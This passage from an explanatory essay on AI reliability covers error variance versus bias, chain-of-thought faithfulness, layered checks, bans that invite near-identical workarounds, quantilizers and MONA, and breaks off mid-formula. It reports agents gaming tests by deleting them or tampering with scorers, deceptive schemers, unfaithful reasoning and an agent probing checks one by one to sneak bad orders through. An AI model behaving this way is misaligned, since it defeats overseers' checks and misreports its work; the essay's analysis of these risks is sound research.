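Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always make runs identical. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order may depend on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may then differ too. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task, with the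 temperature at zero wherever they could set it. The models still often succeeded at a task in some runs and failed in others. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, don't let users set the temperature, so some of their variation may have come from random sampling.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) investigates ambiguous instructions and plans that differ between runs as further sources of variation. Differing results alone therefore don't show that a random draw caused the difference.

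### Bias, variance and a question with four options

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same questions many times and split their errors into two parts. *Bias* is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. *Variance* measures how far the separate runs spread around that average. The researchers' score, *error-incoherence*, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

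error = bias<sup>2</sup> + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error.

The score for a set of questions is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. A score of 0 means the model makes the same error every time, and a score of 1 means its average answer is right and all the error comes from variance.

To score a question with four options, we write the right answer as (1, 0, 0, 0) and each run's choice in the same form. A wrong choice differs from the right answer in two places, so its squared distance from the right answer is 2. A model that is wrong in 10 per cent of runs therefore has an average error of 0.2.

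If the model always picks the same wrong option when it errs, its average answer is (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0). The squared bias is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, which leaves a variance of 0.18 and a score of 0.90. If its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, the squared bias is about 0.013 and the score is 0.93. The scores for perfectly consistent and evenly scattered errors therefore differ by only 0.03. A model that guesses uniformly scores 0.5, because its average answer is far from the right one.

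A model that is wrong in a share e of runs scores 1 − e if it picks the same wrong option every time it errs, and 1 − 2e/3 if its errors are spread evenly. The score depends heavily on how often the model is wrong.

This calculation uses squared error (the Brier score), which Hägele and colleagues define in an appendix. Their main results for multiple-choice questions use the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities. They report similar patterns with both. They also tried counting wrong answers, but did not compute error-incoherence from that measure because it doesn't add up properly over a set of questions. The table applies both the squared and logarithmic versions to a model that answers with a single letter. The logarithmic version replaces zero probabilities with about 10<sup>−12</sup>, as the researchers did. The last column measures shared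 direction more directly, as the chance that two wrong runs gave the same answer.

| Model's answers | Score, squared error | Score, logarithms | Chance that two wrong answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong in 10% of runs, errors spread evenly | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1/3 |
| Wrong in 10% of runs, always the same error | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Uniform guessing (wrong in 75%) | 0.50 | 0.93 | 1/3 |
| Wrong in 90% of runs, errors spread evenly | 0.40 | 0.73 | 1/3 |
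| Wrong in 90% of runs, always the same error | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1 |

Neither version of the score separates scattered errors from consistent ones when errors are rare, but the logarithmic version does better when errors are common. The logarithmic figures here don't apply to the most advanced models in the study, which gave a probability for each option instead of one letter.

The score depends on how often the model is wrong on each question, not on its overall error rate. A model that fails the same 10 questions out of 100 in every run scores 0, while one that fails each question in 10 per cent of runs scores at least 0.90, although both are wrong 10 per cent of the time.

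### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025 but are now well behind the best models. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. They took at least 30 samples for each question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they ran each question three times with each of ten sets of worked examples.

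Their most robust finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of the reasoning or, in software tasks, with the number of actions. To control for difficulty, they split the runs on each question at the median reasoning length. The longer runs had clearly higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

A rise in the score means that a larger share of the error comes from questions on which the model's answers vary between runs, and a smaller share from questions it always gets wrong in the same way. One reader thought the rise was obvious because harder tasks produce more mistakes, but more mistakes can lower the score. If a model went from getting each question wrong in 10 per cent of runs to getting it wrong in 50 per cent, always with the same wrong option, its squared-error score would fall from 0.90 to 0.50.

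As the Qwen3 models grew, their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Even a clear rise would be hard to interpret. Suppose a small model picks a particular wrong option in 40 per cent of runs and a larger one picks it in 10 per cent. Error-incoherence, calculated with squared error, rises from 0.60 to 0.90, even though the larger model still makes the same error whenever it is wrong.

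The researchers also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million adjustable numbers, to imitate an optimiser that moved step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions. Each model received the current position and wrote out the next step in digits. The researchers then let it follow its own steps from 4,096 starting points. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues suggest that the models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

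The software made no random draws while the models followed their paths, because it always took the most probable digit. The variance came from differences between starting points, and running a model again from the same point should give the same path. High variance can therefore come from a process without chance, as with the double pendulum.

The share of the purchasing agent's error that counts as variance depends on what the tester varies between runs, even though the agent behaves the same way in every test. If each run uses a supplier drawn at random, the agent claims an improper refund in 2 per cent of runs, and 98 per cent of its error counts as variance. If the tester instead runs the agent repeatedly on each supplier, the agent errs every time with the faulty suppliers and never with the others, so none of its error counts as variance. Similarly, if a model goes wrong only after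 certain worked examples, Hägele and colleagues' method counts that as variance, even if the examples fully determine the error.

### The dispute over the word "incoherence"

The first versions of the paper and its blog post called the measure simply "incoherence". The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that this word suggests a confused agent with no stable goal, while the score measures only the share of the error that comes from variance rather than bias. A broken model that returns the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent by this measure. A model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth is almost completely incoherent, even though it hardly ever fails. The post also accuses the researchers of stressing the few results in which larger models became more incoherent.

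One of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Much of the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between error-incoherence and model intelligence as "inconsistent". They also soften their claim that scale doesn't imply "supercoherence" to say only that it doesn't imply more coherent errors. They acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined right answer, which limits what it can measure about open-ended or hidden goals.

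The researchers still maintained that the mix of bias and variance in a model's errors matters for safety. In the discussion that followed, one of them argued that a model with high variance and a tiny bias would be much better to have, because any unintended goal would differ between copies of the model and change over time. He made an exception for goals that training had directly rewarded.

That is reassuring about a single failure, but less so about many. Suppose an agent places many orders, and each is 10 units too high or 10 too low at random, plus 1 unit too high every time. The variance is 100 and the squared bias is 1, so the error-incoherence is 0.99. Over 1,000 orders, the random errors largely cancel, typically leaving a total of about 316 units too many or too few, while the bias adds up to 1,000 units. Over a million orders, the figures are 10,000 and one million. A small consistent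 bias can therefore cause most of the damage even when variance makes up 99 per cent of the measured error. Where one bad order can do irreversible harm, averaging doesn't help and the variance may matter more.

Critics also worry about a *deceptive schemer*, a system that behaves well during tests so that it can pursue another goal later. The researcher replied that such a system would count as biased, since it would consistently reach an outcome nobody wanted. But the measurement would detect this bias only if the tests included conditions in which the system misbehaves. For example, the purchasing agent makes no errors on the mock website without the refund fault, so there is nothing to divide into bias and variance.

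Another reader argued that the experiments don't establish that long reasoning makes a model less consistent. For some questions, a long argument may make several answers plausible, while a short one can do so for only one or two. Answers from longer runs would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model answered them. Comparing long and short runs on the same question doesn't rule this out. The researchers also tested reasoning budgets, a setting that lets a model reason for longer, and found that larger budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. This result strengthens the reader's doubt, since it suggests that long reasoning may be partly a sign that a model is undecided rather than the cause of its indecision.

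The researchers also gave a theoretical reason to expect scatter. Language models are dynamical systems, in which each state leads to the next by a rule, and almost no such systems optimise a fixed objective. The objection in the forum post is that almost none produce grammatical English either, yet training produces ones that do. The researcher agreed that every interesting property takes work to train. We therefore can't tell from rarity whether training will produce a capable optimiser before it produces the right goal.

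A defender of the study made the better argument that a capable system with a wrong goal should usually know what serves that goal and do it each time, so scattered failures are some evidence that a system is not of this kind. This seems right, but scattered failures on science questions are weak evidence, because choosing the wrong answer to a chemistry question would serve hardly any goal.

### Do the wrong answers agree?

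Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured shared direction with the quantity in the last column of the table. If n runs on a question are wrong and n<sub>a</sub> of them give the answer a, then

chance of agreement = Σ n<sub>a</sub>(n<sub>a</sub> − 1) ÷ n(n − 1).

The formula leaves out right answers, so a low error rate doesn't by itself raise or lower the result. Two of the Qwen3 models can answer with or without written reasoning. Althoubi switched the reasoning on and off and collected eight answers to each problem, leaving everything else about the model unchanged.

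Althoubi tested two models on five sets of problems, with reasoning turned on and off. In all ten comparisons, a model's wrong answers to the same problem matched each other more often with reasoning on. With the smaller model, agreement rose from 38 to 51 per cent on a set of mathematics problems, and from 65 to 77 per cent on graduate-level science questions. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems that each model got wrong at least twice in each mode. Nine of the ten comparisons had enough problems left, and agreement rose in all nine.

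This result is compatible with what Hägele and colleagues found, though the two can look contradictory. Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues compared long reasoning with short. Hägele and colleagues also counted switches between right and wrong answers, which Althoubi left out. A model that alternates between the right answer and a single wrong one can score high on both measures, as the second row of the table shows. Althoubi also cites an experiment by Ghosal and colleagues in which forcing a model to reason beyond its natural stopping point made its answers more varied again.

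Whether a model's wrong answers agree matters when people run it several times and take the most common answer. Suppose three of eight runs are right. The right answer wins if the other five all differ, but if those five agree, the wrong answer wins and looks well supported. Althoubi found that, for the mathematics problems in the main test set, reasoning had little net effect on the value of such votes. It made wrong answers agree more often, but it also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the runs were right, from 37 to 14 per cent on average across all the sets.

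When a model's answers agree on a wrong option, that doesn't show that the model is pursuing a goal. Althoubi cites a study by Ding in which shuffling the options reduced the accuracy of the majority answer from 50 to 29 per cent. The answers had agreed partly because the model tended to choose the same position in the list.

### Tests on newer models

None of the newer tests repeats Hägele and colleagues' full method, but several address parts of the question. *MortarBench* (2026) asked models about mortgage applications, with two versions of the documents for each question. When a model got the first version wrong, it was more likely to get the second wrong too, by a factor of 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 10.7 for a Gemini model. The paper concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs, not chance.

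The ratios don't fully support that conclusion. Suppose nine questions in ten are easy, with a 2 per cent chance of error, and the tenth is hard, with a 60 per cent chance. Even if every run is an independent draw, an error on the second version is about ten times as likely after an error on the first as after a correct answer, because the first error shows that the question is probably hard. The ratios establish that errors cluster on certain questions. To show that the model holds a false belief, one would also need to know whether it gave the same wrong answer both times.

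*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) provides a clearer example of systematic errors. It tested how well six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, could judge whether AI agents had completed their tasks correctly. Every model was systematically biased, some towards raising false alarms about correct runs and others towards missing real failures.

Rabanser and colleagues found another kind of scatter, in whether an agent succeeds at the same task from one run to the next. They scored each task as (2p − 1)<sup>2</sup>, where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds in 80 per cent of runs scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. All the models scored low, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, or less so. The researchers suggest this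 is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. But the score records only success and failure, so an agent that fails every run in a different way still scores 1.

A consistent error on one task is weaker evidence of a goal than errors that serve the same end on many tasks. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent may repeat the same behaviour on a single task but follow no common strategy across different ones.

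### Different routes to the same end

A strong chess engine may win ten games with ten different sequences of moves. To learn whether failures are systematic, we therefore have to compare outcomes as well as actions. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents used similar kinds of action from run to run but in different orders, and the change in order may not affect the result.

Suppose an agent has to repair a program. In ten runs it deletes the failing tests four times, writes the expected answers into the program three times and tampers with the scorer three times. By Althoubi's formula, the chance that two runs used the same method is

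(4 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 2) ÷ (10 × 9) = 27 per cent.

Yet all ten runs end with a passing score and a program that doesn't work. The agents in the Hugging Face incident also changed their methods while still seeking a higher score.

As with a suspected goal, an investigator should write down the outcome before looking at the runs. The exact text of the altered program would be too detailed a description, and "something went wrong" would be too vague. "Passed the tests without repairing the program" excludes honest failures but covers all three methods.

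Hägele and colleagues measured outcomes in their software tasks by recording which tests each repair passed. Open-ended questions about safety had no single right answer to compare with, so the researchers turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how spread out the lists were. Two answers that would lead to the same decision can still be some distance apart on this measure.

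Measuring by test results has a blind spot of its own, because the ten dishonest repairs would all count as successes with no error. Hägele and colleagues allow for this by dividing bias into two parts:

bias = (behaviour − training objective) + (training objective − intended objective).

They thought the second part of the bias was negligible in their tasks. They worry that it would dominate where the training objective is badly specified, because greater capability reduces the variance and the first part of the bias without bringing the behaviour any closer to what the designers intended.

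## Does explaining an unexpected action make the next one predictable?

Suppose an agent told to repair a program deletes the failing tests instead. Its owner didn't expect this, but she can explain it afterwards. The agent's score depends on having no failed tests, and a deleted test can't fail. Nobody can give a similar explanation for why a fair coin landed heads, because we can only say that heads had a probability of one half.

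An optimised action has a reason, because something about it made it score better than the alternatives. When an optimiser randomises on purpose, the reason explains only the odds of each action. Anna has a good reason to bluff with half her losing hands, but no reason to bluff with this one rather than the one before. Even when an action has a reason of its own, knowing that reason may not help anyone predict the next action.

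### Why explaining is easier than foreseeing

To find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, you could try dividing it by each prime number in turn. You would succeed at the 23rd attempt, with 83. Someone who already has the answer, 83 × 97, can check it with one multiplication.

The gap is larger in chess. Suppose White can force checkmate in two moves and each side always has 30 legal moves. A solver who tries everything may have to check 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 sequences. If somebody shows her White's first move and the right answer to each reply, she has only 30 sequences to check. Similarly, the engineer would need months to inspect all her robot designs, but only a minute to watch the winner knock over the plant.

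A check of this kind shows that the action works. It doesn't rule out a higher-scoring alternative, and doing so may take as much work as the original search. It also doesn't show which part of the action mattered. The engineer can find that out by running the robot again without the plant, but other cases can be harder. The physics of Thompson's evolved circuit, for example, is still only partly explained.

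### What an explanation lets you foresee

The engineer could explain the robot's behaviour in several ways.

| Explanation | What she can foresee |
|---|---|
| It raised the score | The next winner will also score high |
| It used the soil in the plant pot | The robot will do the same wherever it can reach a similar plant |
| Anything heavy that fits in the bin beats floor dirt | In a home without plants, a search will favour robots that collect ash or cat litter |

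Explaining the action by saying that the winner scored high just applies the intentional stance after the event, and she knew the winner would score high before the search began. The explanation about the soil is more useful, but only where there are plants. The general explanation also covers homes she has never seen, so it is the most useful of the three if it's true.

It is also the easiest to get wrong. The same accident could be explained by the search favouring robots that knock over anything on a low stand. To decide between the two explanations, she could run a new search in a flat with a lamp on a low stand and an open sack of cat food on the floor. Fitting the case it came from is only a weak test of an explanation, which must also predict cases that nobody used to find it.

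### AlphaGo's move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, five lines in from the edge. Google, which owns DeepMind, put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake.

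Google gave the same odds for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, the only one he won. So a person can find a move with those odds, which describe only how unusual the move is among human players.

Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, wrote on the day of the game that move 37 explained AlphaGo's odd 15th move, a threat that players usually save for much later. Together with move 29, those two moves helped to win 10 points of territory. Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, says that about 100 moves later, the move 37 stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. But AlphaGo chose its later moves with that stone already on the board, so it would naturally have steered towards positions where the stone was useful. The stone's value at the end is therefore weak evidence that AlphaGo had foreseen how it would help.

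A better reason to think the move was good comes from a 2019 analysis by a different program, KataGo. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo recommended making one exchange of stones first, then playing the same move. The move is therefore unlikely to have been a quirk of AlphaGo, although the two programs learned Go by similar methods.

None of this would help a player guess AlphaGo's next surprise. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) drew more general ideas from AlphaGo's games. Go players say there is only defeat on the second line from the edge, because stones there surround so little. AlphaGo once played six stones along that line because it rated keeping White's stones apart above the territory it gave up.

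AlphaGo also invaded corners early, which textbooks advised against because the usual sequence strengthens the opponent elsewhere. AlphaGo left out some of the usual exchanges, so the opponent gained less. By April 2017, at least one professional had tried this in an official game, and the Korean professional Kim Jiseok had won a tournament game with another of AlphaGo's corner sequences. These players were using AlphaGo's ideas in games it had never played, but a few games can't show how often such ideas would predict AlphaGo's own choice, and nobody was measuring that.

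### Perfect moves that nobody can explain

In some chess endings, people have a complete proof that a move is right but still can't explain why. An *endgame tablebase* lists every position with a given small set of pieces, along with the result of perfect play. A computer builds one by working backwards. It marks every checkmate, then every position where the attacker can deliver one, then every position where all the defender's moves lead to a marked position, and so on.

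The computer scientist Ken Thompson (not the Thompson of the evolved circuit) did this for king and queen against king and rook, an ending with about 1.9 million positions according to ChessBase's *Perfect endgame play*. He later covered endings with up to five pieces. *Can We Solve Chess One Day* (2010) reports that his results showed a player could win certain endings that had been considered drawn for centuries, though it might take more than 100 perfect moves.

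In 1991, Lewis Stiller used a computer with 65,536 processors to analyse a six-piece ending, rook and bishop against two knights. ChessBase's *Endgame tablebases* puts the number of positions at 100 billion and describes one that White wins with 223 accurate moves. Stiller's paper, *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*, includes the best play from a position that takes 243 moves to win.

Strong players usually can't say why a move in one of these very long wins is right, except that the tablebase shows it wins fastest. This is the same kind of explanation as "it raised the score", but it is proven. A grandmaster who has followed the first 100 moves may be hardly better than a beginner at guessing the next one. Anyone with the tablebase can predict that move by looking it up, without understanding why it is right.

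An unexpected move may have no short explanation. A rule that gave the right result for 99 per cent of 100 billion positions would still be wrong about a billion of them. Players also tend to explain a move by how it improves their position, for instance by making the pieces more active. But in a tablebase each position is simply won, drawn or lost, so the words "better" and "worse" lose their meaning, as ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) points out.

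Some chess endings are easier to understand. ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales* describes how the young Peter Leko, later a challenger for the world championship, worked out a winning strategy in his head one night in bed. The next morning, he proved it with flawless play against the computer. It is hard to tell beforehand whether something can be understood this easily. A reader makes this point in the forum discussion *What was so great about move 37*, noting that the ancient Egyptians could neither draw in correct perspective nor do quantum chemistry. People have since learned both, but quantum chemistry takes far more effort.

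### Teaching grandmasters to think like AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could nevertheless read many human chess concepts from its neural network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) later looked for concepts that human players lack, then tested whether grandmasters could learn them.

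AlphaZero compares possible continuations before it moves. For each position along the way, the network produces a long list of numbers, z. The researchers took the continuation AlphaZero preferred (+) and ones it rated lower (−), and looked for a list of weights, v, that satisfied

v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup>

at every step t. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Many lists satisfy this, so the researchers chose the one whose weights had the smallest total size, which tends to set most of them to zero. They treated this list as a concept that the preferred plan increases. For concepts that a plan avoids, they reversed the inequality.

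To find out which candidate concepts were teachable, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 per cent of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because patterns in AlphaZero's games didn't consistently reproduce them better than patterns in human games did.

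Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
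| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Schut and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved when the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure how well the players could predict AlphaZero's choices. The players did much better after studying the examples, but still missed more than half of the puzzles.

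In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before being taught it and two of four afterwards.

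The study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, but the reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, any set of gains that fits these counts has a standard error of at least about 0.32, so the result is less certain than the paper suggests.

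The new puzzles may also have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention both possibilities, though they think the second is less likely to affect players this experienced. A comparison group that studied other AlphaZero positions would have helped to test these explanations. The researchers used such a comparison for the early versions of AlphaZero, which learned less from random positions, but not for the grandmasters.

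The researchers also found it hard to put the concepts into words. They describe one as roughly manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label is an oversimplification. So the grandmasters seem to have become better at predicting AlphaZero without anyone stating its reasons. A tablebase, by contrast, provides a complete proof but hardly improves a player's guesses.

### When the system explains itself

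Reading a reasoning model's written steps seems to be a quicker way to find the reason for an action, and the investigators of the Hugging Face incident relied on those steps. Written reasoning is *faithful* if it includes what determined the answer.

Explaining an unexpected action often doesn't make the next one predictable, because the explanation can leave out what influenced the action. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. It may have to write out more of its reasoning when a task takes many steps.

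Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper in 2025 that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) says GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's because Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information.

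An observer can test a stated reason, like any other explanation, by checking its predictions. Suppose the purchasing agent chooses the same supplier in all ten runs and writes each time that this supplier delivers fastest. A tester slows the supplier's delivery to match the others, and the agent still chooses it every time. She then restores the fast delivery and repairs the website fault that refunds orders, and the agent chooses the supplier only once in ten runs. Fast delivery was a plausible reason, but it predicted the wrong result in both tests. The tester should now expect the agent to favour other suppliers with the refund fault, even if it writes that they deliver fastest.

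## How can a system be overseen when its actions cannot be listed in advance?

The tester who checked the purchasing agent's stated reason could repeat the run as often as she liked because the orders weren't real, but the person overseeing a working system often has to judge an action before seeing its result, or while the system is carrying it out. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described this difficulty in 1960. A computer scientist at IBM replied within months that there was nothing to fear.

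### Wiener and Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He pointed to draughts programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He accepted that people might in principle be able to understand anything a machine does, but thought this might take them far longer than the machine takes to do it. Their criticism would then come too late, as when a driver sees a wall too late to stop.

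An off switch helps only if the owner learns in time that he should use it. Wiener compared the owner of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he can't feel the position of his limbs. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output, for example, could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. If people can't interfere in time, Wiener concluded, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

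Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's draughts program, answered Wiener that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote. He argued that, apart from rare malfunctions, nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* shortens the passage; the version in Pessimists Archive's *The original AI doomer* includes the words "Wiener to the contrary".

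Samuel was right about where the behaviour comes from. Knocking over the potted plant is a subsidiary intention in his sense, because the engineer asked for weight in the bin and the search found a way to put it there. But this gave the engineer no earlier warning, so Samuel's reply does not answer Wiener's point about delay. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. That was fair for the computers of the time, few of which learned strategies of their own. But in the Hugging Face incident, the agents had a cheat that worked across the whole set of tasks within four hours.

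### Three safeguards that each fail once in 100

Engineers who can't foresee every failure usually add layers of protection. Suppose a company puts three checks on its purchasing agent's orders, and each check misses one bad order in 100. If the checks fail independently, the chance that all three miss the same bad order is

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000.

An agent that mistypes 1,000 orders a year would get one past all three checks about once in a thousand years.

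Suppose the company now trains the agent by trial and error in a simulation that includes the checks, and rewards every saving that gets through. A bad order earns a refund only if it passes all three checks, so training reinforces exactly the bad orders that every check misses. Five million varied attempts will almost certainly include such an order, by the same arithmetic as for rare exploits among random designs.

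The agent needs far fewer attempts if it can see which check stopped it. Suppose the checks cover the price, the wording of the invoice and the delivery date, in that order. The agent can vary the price until the order passes the first check, which takes about 100 attempts, then keep that price and start varying the wording. It passes all three checks after about 300 attempts on average, instead of a million.

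The checks may not be independent either. If all three rely on the supplier's own record of refunds, and that record is wrong for one bad order in 1,000, all three will miss those orders. Each check could still have an overall failure rate of 1 per cent, but the combined rate would be at least 1,000 times higher than the one in a million found by multiplying the three rates. Random testing would seldom reveal a combined failure. By the 3/n rule, the company would need to test three million bad orders without a miss to support a rate of one in a million.

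Layered checks regain much of their value if the company suspends the agent after its first blocked order. An agent trying bad orders at random then has only about a one in a million chance of getting one through. Suspension doesn't help if the agent can work out beforehand which orders will pass, because it can then rule out the others in its own calculations, where no check records them.

### Forbidding what has already gone wrong

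A designer who has seen a bad action can forbid it, but the system may then find a similar action that is still allowed. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first the AI tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. Once it becomes capable enough, it plans to give people heroin. When the programmers deduct 100 points for giving anyone heroin, it turns to cocaine. When they ban every drug on the official list, it starts to research a new one. When they ban it from giving people drugs of any kind, it plans to pay humans to do so.

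Each new plan is the highest-scoring option that the programmers haven't penalised. It resembles the last one because it also produces happiness by putting a substance into someone's brain. After some of the penalties, the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish, so the programmers think they have fixed the problem until the AI becomes capable of something new.

The pattern of endless bans requires a search that selects actions for their results, a domain with too many similar options to check, and a designer who can't state exactly what she wants. Noughts and crosses has so few squares that a designer who bans the centre can be certain no other square serves the same purpose. A chess programmer doesn't need endless bans, because the program already has an exact definition of winning.

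Below the entry, one commenter agrees with the argument but doubts that sensible people would build a system that maximises something and then subtract penalties for bad ways of achieving it. He thinks the example counts against that whole design. The reply is that other advanced systems will probably also maximise something over a rich domain, including those designed to do what their overseers approve of. A reader of *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* objects that the people who correct today's chatbots know them well enough to write a patch that covers more than one case. Both objections are reasonable for systems whose next move the programmers can roughly foresee. The programmers in the example keep falling behind because each increase in capability adds options they haven't considered.

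Arbital recommends listing what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. The company could limit its purchasing agent to a list of 200 suppliers that somebody has inspected. The agent would then miss any cheaper honest supplier not on the list. It could also still claim improper refunds if an inspector had overlooked the fault on an approved supplier's website.

### Choosing at random from the better options

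Jessica Taylor proposed limiting how hard a system searches, so that the designer doesn't have to list good or bad actions. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, introduces the idea with a system that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't take into account whether it causes a crash. Taylor's *quantilizer* (2016) needs a trusted distribution D, such as the trades that experienced human traders make and how often they make them. It ranks these actions by the objective, keeps the top share q, and draws one at random in proportion to its probability under D. With q at 0.01, it draws from the best 1 per cent of what the traders might do.

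Discarding 99 per cent of the distribution can make each remaining action at most 100 times as probable. In general, if Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer chooses action a,

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

If an exploit has a probability of one in a million under D, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it with a probability of at most one in 10,000. An optimiser that finds the same exploit and gives it the highest score is certain to choose it. The quantilizer's bound applies to every exploit, including those nobody has thought of.

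By the same reasoning, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 causes, on average, at most 100 times as much harm as the trusted actions do. This limit is useful only if the trusted actions are very safe. If human traders cause serious damage in one decision out of 200, the quantilizer could cause it in up to half of its decisions.

A quantilizer is in one respect harder to predict than an ordinary optimiser, because it draws its action at random. Someone with a copy of the program and enough computing power could work out exactly what an ordinary optimiser will choose, but not which action a quantilizer will draw. The random draw also prevents the quantilizer from reliably selecting the strangest option, which makes the loss of predictability worthwhile for someone who mainly worries about exploits she hasn't imagined.

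Choosing at random from the top 1 per cent of options gives lower scores than choosing the best one. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top 1 per cent average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 10,000 random options is about 3.9 above it. A smaller q gives higher scores but a weaker bound. When q is one in a million, the bound no longer rules out choosing the exploit every time.

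The protection also weakens with repeated use. If each decision has a one in 10,000 chance of an exploit, a system that makes 10,000 independent decisions has a 63 per cent chance of at least one. The protection is weaker still when the system chooses a long plan step by step. If it draws each of ten steps from the top 1 per cent, a particular sequence could become up to 100<sup>10</sup> times as probable as under D, so fairly normal steps can form a plan no trader would carry out. The designer can avoid this by ranking whole plans, but then she needs a trusted distribution of whole plans, which is harder to obtain.

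Researchers have tried quantilizers on simple simulated tasks, but the evidence for them is still mainly mathematical. *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introduction for general readers, describes them as promising but "just theoretical right now".

### Rewarding only steps that an overseer approves

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a training method that removes the reward for plans the overseer doesn't understand. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a, in situation s, with the highest value of

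reward(s, a) + expected later rewards.

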